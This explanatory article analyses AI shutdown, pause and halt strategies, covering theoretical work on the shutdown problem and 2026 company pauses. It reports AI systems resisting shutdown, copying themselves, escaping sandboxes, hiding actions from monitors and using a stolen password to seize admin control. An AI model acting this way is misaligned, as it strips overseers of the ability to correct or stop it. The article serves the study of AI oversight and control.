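# When AI shutdown and development-pause strategies hold, and when they fail

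## What shutdown and pause strategies are, and what makes one robust

Shutdown and pause strategies are plans to lower the risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by shutting down a running system, pausing the training of new systems for some months, or halting a whole line of research for decades. Supporters argue that AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to control them, and that a stop would give people time to catch up. Critics doubt the danger, or doubt that anyone could enforce a stop against a rival who stood to gain by ignoring it.

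Public debate conflates different ways of stopping AI. A shutdown switches off AI systems that are already running. In March 2026, signatories of a Pro-Human AI Declaration demanded human authority to turn powerful systems off immediately, according to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). A pause is a temporary stop, with an intended end, to the training or improvement of frontier models, the most capable models so far. *AI #195*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra among recent frontier models. In early 2023, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause.

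A halt is long or open-ended, and ends only when developers meet a stated safety condition. The same institute's October 2025 statement against superintelligence is one. Pacing means slowing development without stopping it: in September 2026 the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the laboratories, in a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), to set up a mutually agreed framework for doing so. An off switch is the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt development on demand, whether or not anyone uses it. Anthropic's proposal of June 2026, for an option to pause, comes close to this. (The Pro-Human signatories use "off-switch" for the shutdown of running systems, which is a different thing.)

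Training is the long computation that fits a model to its data, and inference is running the finished model. Both use compute, meaning chips and the arithmetic they perform. Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. If training stops, developers can still run existing models. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. If better methods halve the compute required every year, then after three years a legal limit of 10²⁶ FLOP allows a model that would have taken 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. A lead is the time a trailing developer needs to reach the leader's present capability. A company with a six-month lead that pauses alone for a year comes back roughly six months behind.

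### From the 2023 letter to Team Human

The 2023 letter made headlines but did not affect the industry's pace, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. When the Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025, it dropped the time limit. The new thirty-word statement, printed in full in Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, called for prohibiting superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Superintelligence here means systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, said it was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. Under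 the definitions above it is still a halt, and it would be hard to lift because the statement makes nobody responsible for declaring that a consensus exists.

Anthropic, itself an AI developer, made a similar request in *When AI builds itself*, which Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* dates to 4 June 2026. The piece concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human work. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, and that the length of task AI models can complete reliably was doubling about every four months. It acknowledged that counts of code overstate productivity and that people still choose the research goals. It described three possible futures: the trend stalls, AI does most of the work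 while humans set direction, or AI systems design their successors alone. It thought the second was the most likely on present evidence.

Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of stopping, and said it expected to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It did not offer to stop on its own, and argued that a pause by one laboratory would do little more than change who is in the lead.

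Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing, at a valuation near $1 trillion, only days before its call for a pause. That is a fair reason to suspect the company's motives, but it has no bearing on whether a verified pause would work. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) denies that self-improving software leads to an autonomous, all-powerful system. If that is correct, the case for an off switch is much weaker, but it still has some force because Anthropic's middle scenario involves very fast progress without requiring a closed loop of self-improvement.

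"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from AI company employees to the US government, appeared on 28 July. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives signed it; Willison (2026) names OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei. The signatories asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* stresses that they asked for mechanisms to be prepared, not for development to slow now. People could therefore sign it while disagreeing about when or whether to use the tools. Amodei went further in September, publishing an essay in favour of a global slowdown, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*.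 The same month, legislators in Washington and London proposed outright bans on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'*.

The Team Human campaign brought the argument to a mass audience on 3 October 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, more than 60 well-known online creators lead it. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the campaign, says these creators have more than 300 million subscribers combined. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) cautions that this figure is not a count of unique people or signatures. The campaigners want a global slowdown through international agreements, with monitoring of specialised chips and an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Their demand is broader than that of the employees' letter and, unlike the 2025 statement, sets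 no condition for lifting the slowdown.

### What every such strategy takes for granted

All these proposals depend on assumptions of three kinds.

Some assumptions are about the technology needed to build dangerous AI. If it takes huge numbers of specialised chips in a few large buildings, whoever controls the chips can control who builds it. But if better algorithms make it possible on a modest cluster, a limit on large training runs would restrict the wrong projects. Anthropic and the Internet Governance Project also disagree about whether to expect runaway self-improvement, and a strategy built to prevent it is of little use if it won't happen.

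Assumptions about actors concern who must take part and why they would. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion piece, gives the United States roughly 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 and the European Union about 5. On those figures, two governments cover 90 percent of the capacity, so few parties would need to agree. Whether they would be willing is less certain. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the standard model from game theory, in which every laboratory would rather that all slow down than that all race, yet each does better by racing whatever the others do. This model may be too pessimistic, because a developer who thinks that racing will probably end in catastrophe for everyone, itself included, does best to stop if the others stop. Such a developer needs assurance that the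 others will stop, and Anthropic's conditional promise makes sense on that reading. Companies also face a legal obstacle, because an agreement to slow down can look like a cartel. The Center for AI Safety notes a lawsuit that already accuses four of them of forming one.

Enforcement assumptions cover how the parties would discover a breach and respond to it. Anthropic distinguishes detecting that a hidden project exists from verifying that the other parties really have stopped, which is harder. It considers even detection difficult because a training run is far easier to conceal than a missile silo, the inputs have many ordinary uses, and whoever continues in secret could take the lead. The parties must also agree in advance on what triggers a pause, what lifts it and who judges. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that verification can work for complex technology,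 but adds that such regimes took decades to build.

### Four tests of robustness

A strategy is robust if it still works when its assumptions are somewhat wrong, and if it leaves the world no worse off when it fails. Four questions test for this.

- Does it tolerate error in its assumptions? Somebody who sets a compute limit has to guess how much compute is dangerous. If a guess that is wrong by a factor of three ruins the plan, the plan is fragile, because three years of the halving above would produce a larger error than that.
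- Does it survive a defector? The answer depends on who defects and how much compute they hold. An agreement might absorb a cheat with one percent of the world's chips and still collapse if a major power walks out.
- Does it last as long as it is needed? A six-month pause suits a problem that takes six months. Nobody knows how long it would take to make very capable systems safe, so a fixed term is a bet.
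- Is the world worse off if it ends early? During a pause unused chips and methods can pile up, an overhang that allows a sudden jump afterwards. The careful developers may also have lost their lead to careless ones.

A strategy can pass one of these tests at the expense of another. For example, a long halt does well on duration, but its length may also create the largest overhang.

### Survival as a chain of failures: a worked example

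Much of the literature on stopping AI consists of scenario analysis, in which an analyst describes a handful of possible paths, states what would have to be true for each, and works out the consequences. Examples include the four trajectories in a report by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, and the five plans in *AI 2040*. The method is good at exposing hidden assumptions, but it cannot show that a path is likely or that the list of paths is complete. Any probabilities it produces depend on the ones the analyst assumed at the start.

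*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), begins with a two-premise argument. The first premise is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and the second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Destroy" covers extinction, near-extinction and loss of human autonomy, over a few thousand years. Humanity survives only if at least one premise is false, and the paper identifies four main ways that could happen.

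The first is a technical plateau, where the science proves too hard. Cappelen and colleagues object that AI could improve AI, and that millions of human-level systems running the economy and the weapons would be dangerous even without superintelligence. Sceptics reply that larger language models will never learn to plan and that training data is running out. Cappelen and colleagues think the sceptics' points matter for the next few decades, but much less for the next few thousand years.

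The second route, called a cultural plateau, is a ban on research that makes AI more capable. It is hard to define what the ban should cover. A rule that permits today's systems but forbids general intelligence is vague, and a clear rule might have to outlaw machine learning altogether. A ban is also hard to achieve because there is no global agreement that the danger is real, the commercial temptation is great, and each party in the race collects the rewards of continuing while everyone shares the risk.

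An AI accident might persuade people to support a ban on AI development, but the accidents most likely to happen are too small to do so. The cause would also have to be plainly the AI and not some fixable detail. The Hindenburg disaster ended airship travel, yet cars kill over a million people a year and nobody bans them. A working shutdown mechanism could therefore do harm in the long run. If it stops an AI system from destroying a city in 2030, the public may see no reason for a ban, and a stronger system may defeat the same mechanism in 2040. In *Responses to Critics*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne deny that this favours causing accidents, but they want people to be ready to use one politically if it happens. They also doubt that labour unrest over automation could produce an effective ban, since a ban in Europe would bind neither America nor China, and countries without a ban would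 gain a growth advantage.

Alignment, the third route, means that powerful systems have no goals that lead them to destroy us. They cite three obstacles to it: competition for scarce resources, AI systems' reasons to resist human control, and market pressure. For example, if a harmless system left for space, the laboratories would go back to work on one they could exploit.

The last route is oversight, in which humans reliably detect dangerous systems and disable them, for instance with a shutdown button. Every such safeguard depends on something fallible, and small risks accumulate. If the chance of failure is one in a thousand each year, the chance of at least one failure over a thousand years is about 63 percent. Better AI may improve the safeguards, but Cappelen and colleagues expect periods when the danger outpaces them.

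Destruction requires all four routes to fail, so the philosophers multiply. If *t*, *b*, *a* and *o* are the chances that a technical plateau, a ban, alignment and oversight succeed, each on the supposition that the earlier ones have failed, then

P(destruction) = (1 − *t*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *a*)(1 − *o*).

They work this out for several imaginary estimators:

| Estimator | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
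|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Ban fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The paper mistakenly applies that ratio to their chances of survival, which differ by a factor of about three. Someone who gives each route to survival a 5 to 25 percent chance of working gets a risk between 32 and 81 percent; the paper's lower figure of 24 percent is an error. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that estimating the risk at below 5 percent takes a lot of confidence. Even with an 80 percent chance of a plateau of either kind, alignment and oversight together must work at least three times in four to bring the risk down to 5 percent.

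The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that the list leaves out other ways to survive, such as well-behaved AI systems restraining dangerous ones, and that the product is therefore only an upper bound. Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that the overestimate is large.

The words "on the supposition that the earlier ones have failed" matter most for anyone proposing a ban, because a failed ban can change the odds that alignment succeeds. For the moderate optimist, a campaign that raises the chance of a lasting ban from 50 to 60 percent lowers the risk from 6.25 to 5 percent if nothing else changes. But if a failed ban leaves an overhang and a scramble that cut alignment's chance of success from 50 to 30 percent, the campaign raises the risk to 7 percent. The campaign leaves the risk unchanged if alignment's chance falls to 37.5 percent. If the ban instead allowed ten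 years of useful safety research before it failed, alignment's chance would rise and the campaign would lower the risk to below 5 percent.

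## Switching off an AI system that is already running

Shutdown is the least demanding of the stopping strategies because developers can keep building AI, provided that people can switch off a system that turns out to be dangerous. It still depends on five conditions: somebody notices the danger in time, somebody with the authority to act decides to do so, people can reach every running copy, the system does not prevent them from switching it off, and society can cope without it. If each condition held 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, a shutdown would work about 77 percent of the time. The conditions are not independent, though, because heavy reliance on a system will make an outage harder for society to bear and will also make whoever has the authority hesitate longer.

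### Noticing the danger and deciding to act

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision.) According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were the likely cause and moved to contain them. It later paused some of its training as well. Even a perfect off switch would not have prevented the attack, because the people who could have used it did not know they needed to until a week after the attack ended.

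It is therefore not enough for a system to obey shutdown commands. In 2023, the computer scientists Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed a stricter standard called shutdown instructability. According to *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), the standard requires, among other things, that the system ensure people issue a shutdown command whenever its continued operation would do more harm than good. A system that obeys every command but leaves its overseers uninformed fails this standard.

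*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) points out that even people who see the danger may be tempted to keep the system running for its benefits. The temptation is strongest when the operator bears the cost of an outage and other people bear most of the risk. Suppose a day's outage costs a company $50 million, and an incident that a shutdown would avert would cost the company $1 billion and the world $100 billion in total. Ordering the shutdown is then in the company's interest only if it puts the chance of an incident above 5 percent, while the public benefits from a shutdown at any chance above 0.05 percent. This is an argument for letting someone outside the company order a shutdown, although a government's order binds only the operators within its reach.

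### Reaching every copy

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights. Developers of closed models keep the file on computers they control and sell access to it, so they can cut everyone off at once. Developers of open-weight models publish the file, and anyone can download it, copy it and run it on their own hardware without an internet connection. If the developer withdraws the download, existing copies still work, and revoking the licence stops only the users who choose to comply. To recall the model, a government would have to search private computers all over the world, and it could never be sure it had found every copy.

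How much this matters depends on how far open models trail closed ones. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, gave its top score of 58 to Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5.5. Xiaomi claimed 46.3 on the same index for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the leading open-weight model, SiliconANGLE reported that month. With a gap of about 12 points, a dangerous new capability will probably appear first in a closed model, which its developer can still switch off. Nobody can switch the capability off after an open model has it too. The lag therefore gives people limited time to find out whether a capability is dangerous and to keep developers from publishing open models that have it.

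Closed weights can also end up outside the developer's control if someone steals them or the system copies itself. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) lists ways a capable agent might avoid being switched off, including copying itself to new servers, disabling its off switch, making threats and blocking access to its power supply.

### The shutdown problem

Thornley, a philosopher, defines the shutdown problem as the task of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent that did nothing would satisfy the first two requirements. It is difficult to satisfy them with an agent that is also competent, and Thornley proves three theorems about why.

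Suppose an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. If it would rather stay on, it reliably tries to prevent the press, and if it would rather be off, it tries to cause one. For example, an agent might value staying on at 10 and being shut down at 2, and expect a 50 percent chance of a press if it does nothing and 10 percent if it tries to prevent it. Doing nothing is then worth 6 on average and interfering 9.2, so it tries to prevent the press.

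The theorem assumes six things about the agent. Four are requirements of consistency:

- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Its preference between two options does not depend on what else is on offer.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better outcome.
- It does not care about shifts of probability between outcomes it finds equally good.

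The fifth assumption is that the agent thinks at least one step ahead. The sixth is that it cares only about the consequences of interfering, not about the act itself.

The second theorem concerns how often an agent will have a preference about the button. It adds the assumption that, given any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or finds them exactly equal. For example, an agent that prefers discovering more facts to fewer might find zero to five facts in either a short run or a long run, which makes 36 pairs of one short run and one long run. Thornley shows that the agent can lack a preference in at most six of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other, which gives it a reason to influence the button.

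Interfering with shutdown usually takes time and computing power, but the third theorem suggests that this won't always deter agents. An agent that will accept a little less now to get more later will, in some cases, also accept a little less now to control whether it is still running later. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up for that control. Since an agent needs patience to be useful, Thornley sees a trade-off between usefulness and willingness to shut down.

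None of this shows that real AI systems satisfy the theorems' assumptions. Thornley presents the theorems as a guide for designers, who can look for an assumption that a useful agent could safely violate. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found in *ShutdownMod* that none of seven recent models complied with shutdown requests in every scenario, though overall refusal rates were only 0.8 to 3.6 percent.

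### Thorstad's critique

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that people use the proofs to support a much stronger claim, though he does not dispute the proofs themselves. People who worry about existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably permanent) often meet the objection that we could just turn a malfunctioning AI off. To answer it, they need to show that agents would resist shutdown in the particular situations where continuing to run would cause a catastrophe and people had asked them to stop. Experiments on harmless tasks do not show this. Neither does the observation that staying on helps with most goals, because an agent may have several goals, and some, such as respecting what people want, may count against staying on.

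Thornley's first theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down. A request would change the agent's beliefs, since it is evidence that something terrible may happen if the agent continues. The request may also break the theorem's sixth assumption, because an agent that cares about human wishes will not be indifferent between interfering with a shutdown button before anyone has objected and doing so after an urgent request to stop. Thorstad compares this to his dog, who will eat something disgusting off the pavement if left alone but drops it when told. He concedes that the dog is not perfectly obedient, but says it will not eat him.

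He raises a similar objection to a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) that a trained agent is likely to avoid shutdown in some situations unlike any in its training. The theorem assumes that the agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. By that logic, an agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes would have at least an even chance of stealing an albino one, but current models generalise better than that.

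An AI system can also avoid shutdown without destroying humanity. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the argument from shutdown avoidance supports a conclusion of catastrophe only if agents see the complete disempowerment of humanity as necessary for staying on. An agent that could hide a copy of itself would not need to disempower humanity to stay on.

Thorstad's point about beliefs goes back to *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which models a robot that is unsure what a human wants and a human who is at least somewhat rational. The robot then has a positive reason to let the human switch it off, because the human's decision is evidence about whether the robot's plan is good.

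This reason can disappear if the human makes mistakes. Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 90 percent chance of being worth +10 and a 10 percent chance of being worth −10. It expects 8 if it goes ahead without asking. If it defers to a human who never errs, it expects 9, because the human blocks the plan whenever it is bad. If the human misjudges good and bad plans alike with probability *e*, deferring is worth 9 − 10*e*. Once the human gets more than one case in ten wrong, the robot does better by going ahead without asking. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes another way for deference to fail, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves identified. A robot that can get the same information elsewhere may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs and only then decide.

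The best reply to Thorstad, though, is that a shutdown matters only when something has already gone wrong. An agent that respects human wishes and treats a request to stop as a serious warning is unlikely to be about to cause a catastrophe. The agents that people urgently need to switch off will disproportionately have distorted goals or mistaken beliefs, so they might not comply even if most agents would. A shutdown plan therefore has to allow for resistance. But this reply does not show that such agents are likely to exist, and Thorstad is right that an argument for existential risk needs evidence that they are.

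### What a willing agent costs

Thorstad also concludes that solving the shutdown problem can make AI worse at its job. His example is the method in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, by Cullen, Garland and colleagues, including Thornley (2026), which rejects the assumption that an agent can compare any two prospects. The method trains an agent to have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths, so that it has no reason to give anything up for a longer run.

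During training, the agent plays the same small game many times without remembering its earlier choices. The reward for collecting a coin of value *c* on attempt *i* is

λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*,

where λ is a number below 1, *a* is how often the agent has already chosen this length of run, *k* is how many lengths are available, and *m* is the most it could collect in a run of this length. Say λ is 0.9 and there are two lengths. An agent that has picked the long run twice gets a multiplier of 0.9 if it picks it again on the third attempt, and about 1.11 if it switches to the short one. It scores best by choosing between the lengths at random and then collecting as much as it can in the time it has.

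Agents that Cullen and colleagues trained in this way from scratch scored 11 and 18 percent higher on "usefulness" in unfamiliar games than conventionally trained agents, and a language model achieved the maximum. Usefulness here means the share of the available coins that an agent collects given the length of run it picked, and Thorstad objects that this measure leaves out the real loss. If the short run offers a coin worth 2 and the long run a coin worth 4, a conventional agent always takes the long run and gets 4. The new agent picks each half the time and averages 3, yet both have perfect usefulness. If the long run's coin is worth 100 instead, the averages are 100 and 51. With two lengths, the agent never loses more than half of what was available, but there is no limit on the absolute size of the loss.

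Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their definition differs from the ordinary one. They chose it because an agent that reliably picks the longer run is also liable to resist shutdown. They also expect a more advanced agent of this type to behave as if it could not affect its own chances of being shut down, like a person who is certain that nothing could change their date of death but can still save and plan. The agent would then do worse mainly on tasks where it ought to keep itself running. But it also would not try to avoid conduct likely to get it switched off. Thorstad compares it to someone who reasons that, whether or not they end up in jail, they are better off not paying their taxes.

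The forum version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that training cut the average probability that two language models would pay to influence the timing of their shutdown, from 0.62 to 0.30 in one model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in the other. This is real progress for a cheap method, but people are still far from being able to rely on either model to shut down.

### An AI that wants to be switched off

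Conitzer takes the opposite approach and makes shutdown the AI's main goal. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), with a shutdown button between the inner and outer walls. If it can't reach the button, its next-best option is to do useful work for people. The designers deliberately make the inner wall weak, so that an AI with any capability that would worry them could break through it. For instance, they could set up a website that opens the inner sandbox when the AI visits it. An AI that gained unrestricted access to the web would then use it to switch itself off.

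Conitzer gives an informal proof that people who use this design will never create a dangerous system, on four assumptions:

- For every dangerous level of capability, some lower level is already enough to break out of the inner sandbox.
- Developers will try out a system between those two levels, and finish evaluating it before they try anything more powerful.
- That system will immediately break out and press the button.
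- People will then immediately stop creating stronger AI.

The proof is that before building a dangerous system, developers would have tested a weaker one that switched itself off, and they would have stopped development at that point.

The second assumption rules out large jumps in capability. Suppose systems become dangerous at level 8 and can break out of the inner sandbox at level 5. A developer that moves from level 4 to level 6 gets a warning that it would miss by going straight to level 9. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, as Anthropic reported in June, a developer that tests one new system a year faces an eightfold increase in task length between tests. Smaller steps and more frequent tests would make the assumption more likely to hold. Developers would still have to anticipate every dangerous capability, because the inner sandbox has to be vulnerable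 to each one.

The fourth assumption is harder to secure because it amounts to a halt on development, which is a much more ambitious strategy than a shutdown. On this account, a shutdown protects people only if that halt is ready to take effect once the warning comes. Everyone capable of building a stronger system has to stop, including competitors who never saw the warning or don't believe it. Conitzer worries that even a developer who saw the warning will reinforce the inner sandbox and restart the system to get the work done. After enough rounds of this, the inner sandbox would be too strong to give any warning.

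Conitzer presents the theorem to show how much has to go right, not to reassure. He recommends using the design alongside other safety methods, where it might help even if the designers overlooked some dangerous capability, because a different capability might trigger the shutdown first.

### Living with the outage

A successful shutdown can itself cause damage. Conitzer imagines a system that can't find a way to press its own shutdown button and works so well that people come to depend on it for their survival, until one day it works out how to switch itself off. People could go back to an older model, unless the damage came too quickly or the older model could now use the same method. People face the same problem when they order the shutdown themselves. If hospitals or power grids had no other way to operate, a quick decision would be nearly impossible, so a credible shutdown plan needs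 fallback systems and people who have practised using them.

A shutdown plan has to work before a rogue system spreads to computers around the world. After that, people would have to attack the infrastructure it runs on, and the outage would be far worse. RAND, an American policy research organisation, assessed three options for countering such a system in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) and found none of them promising. Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions high above the Earth and a shutdown of the global internet would both be very hard to carry out worldwide and would cause enormous collateral damage. Specialised software to hunt the rogue system down or crowd it out might itself escape control.

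### Succeeding every time

Emergency shutdown has to work repeatedly, because developers will keep building new systems. Suppose a system dangerous enough to need one appears once every five years on average, and one shutdown in twenty fails. The chance of a failure is then about 1 percent a year, and the chance of no failure over 50 years is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 percent. To raise that to 90 percent, people would have to cut the yearly risk to about 0.2 percent.

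This calculation assumes that the yearly risk stays the same. If people learn from experience and halve it every ten years, the chance of 50 years without a failure rises to about 82 percent. If it doubles every ten years because systems become more capable and more numerous faster than the safeguards improve, the chance falls to about 4 percent. *AI Survival Stories* makes the same kind of calculation over a thousand years, but whether the yearly risk rises or falls makes a large difference even within a single lifetime. A failed shutdown need not be a catastrophe, and after a small failure people may be able to repair the weak link.

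## Pauses by single companies in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused parts of their work during 2026, though no law or treaty required it. Most of these pauses lasted a few weeks, other work continued during all of them, and in every case the company itself decided when to resume. The pauses affected pretraining and reinforcement learning. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, developers reward the model for completing tasks.

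| What stopped | When | Why | What continued | What ends or ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its newest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Hugging Face attack; Astra's hacking ability | Smaller runs, other research | OpenAI's new security rules |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same | Smaller runs | The same rules |
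| OpenAI: training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | About 20 September to 1 October | A research model reached the internet | Work with weaker models | Repairs after a break-out test |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September | Safety concerns | Work on later versions | No stated condition |
| Anthropic: riskier training environments, some hacking tests | Several weeks, announced 31 August | Models reached outside systems during tests | Other training | Anthropic's judgement |
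| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, November to January | A higher safety standard; no incident | Smaller research, product releases | Anthropic's judgement in January |

### OpenAI's two pauses

The first pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also hacked four other services. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped every research run in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access, then allowed runs to resume case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release.

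On 7 August, OpenAI also announced that Astra, a model it was developing, might reach the level of hacking ability the company calls Critical, and it slowed the model's release. This may have been the first time a frontier laboratory committed to slowing one of its own models because of hacking risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI said the pause "did not halt all research". Smaller training runs continued, and safety research had priority in moving to the newly secured computers. The rules that came with the pause may slow the company more than the pause itself. OpenAI now monitors its models' use of tools during training, which takes additional compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored. If inference compute were the only bottleneck, the company would lose about two months of work a year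 to monitoring, compared with two weeks to the pause.

OpenAI paused its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later it released GPT-6 Astra, built on its largest training run to date, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The paused run was for future versions of Astra, so customers waiting for GPT-6 Astra would not have noticed that pause. However, OpenAI says it also delayed parts of Astra's own development and release.

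The second pause was wider. It began after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September. But training resumed on 1 October, so the 11-day pause reported in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* would have begun around 20 September.

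Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and barred internet access during frontier training. It also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while evading its monitors. Testing the environments is a more convincing way to end a pause than waiting two weeks, because the environments could and did fail the test. But OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and decided when the repairs were good enough.

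Two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

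OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. A rival that had promised to pause for as long as OpenAI did would have stayed paused unnecessarily during those weeks.

No rival had promised that, and competitors kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, about two days into the pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before it ended. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slower pace ten days before the Opus launch. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, the company answered that his call applied to models that can fully automate AI research, not to current models. It expected developers to be able to train such models soon.

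On 28 September OpenAI also stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, over safety concerns. This protects the public from a model that OpenAI does not trust, but it does much less to limit recursive self-improvement, because a company can use an unreleased model in its own research. OpenAI kept working on the series, which has since reached GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Anthropic's promise and Anthropic's delay

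Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, required stricter safeguards for more capable models, and Anthropic committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

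The company had revised the policy before. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the detailed warning-sign tests promised for the fourth level were missing. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one contained capability thresholds for the fourth level. That may be a reasonable way to update a policy, but rivals have little reason to rely on a stopping rule that the company can rewrite.

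Anthropic still stopped some work after February. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, four of its models got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. In one case, an early version of a model found a stored password and used it to take administrator control of another organisation's system. Anthropic suspended some hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments. It also withheld its Mythos model from general release between February and June. The newsletter Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as later writing that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

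The largest stop became widely known on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment first, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. In the same essay he called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so he would probably object to calling Anthropic's delay a "pause".

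UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research continued, which makes up for some of the lost time. But dozens of engineers moved from capabilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. A transfer of that size could slow the company for longer than six weeks. According to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule that after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to make future ones more capable.

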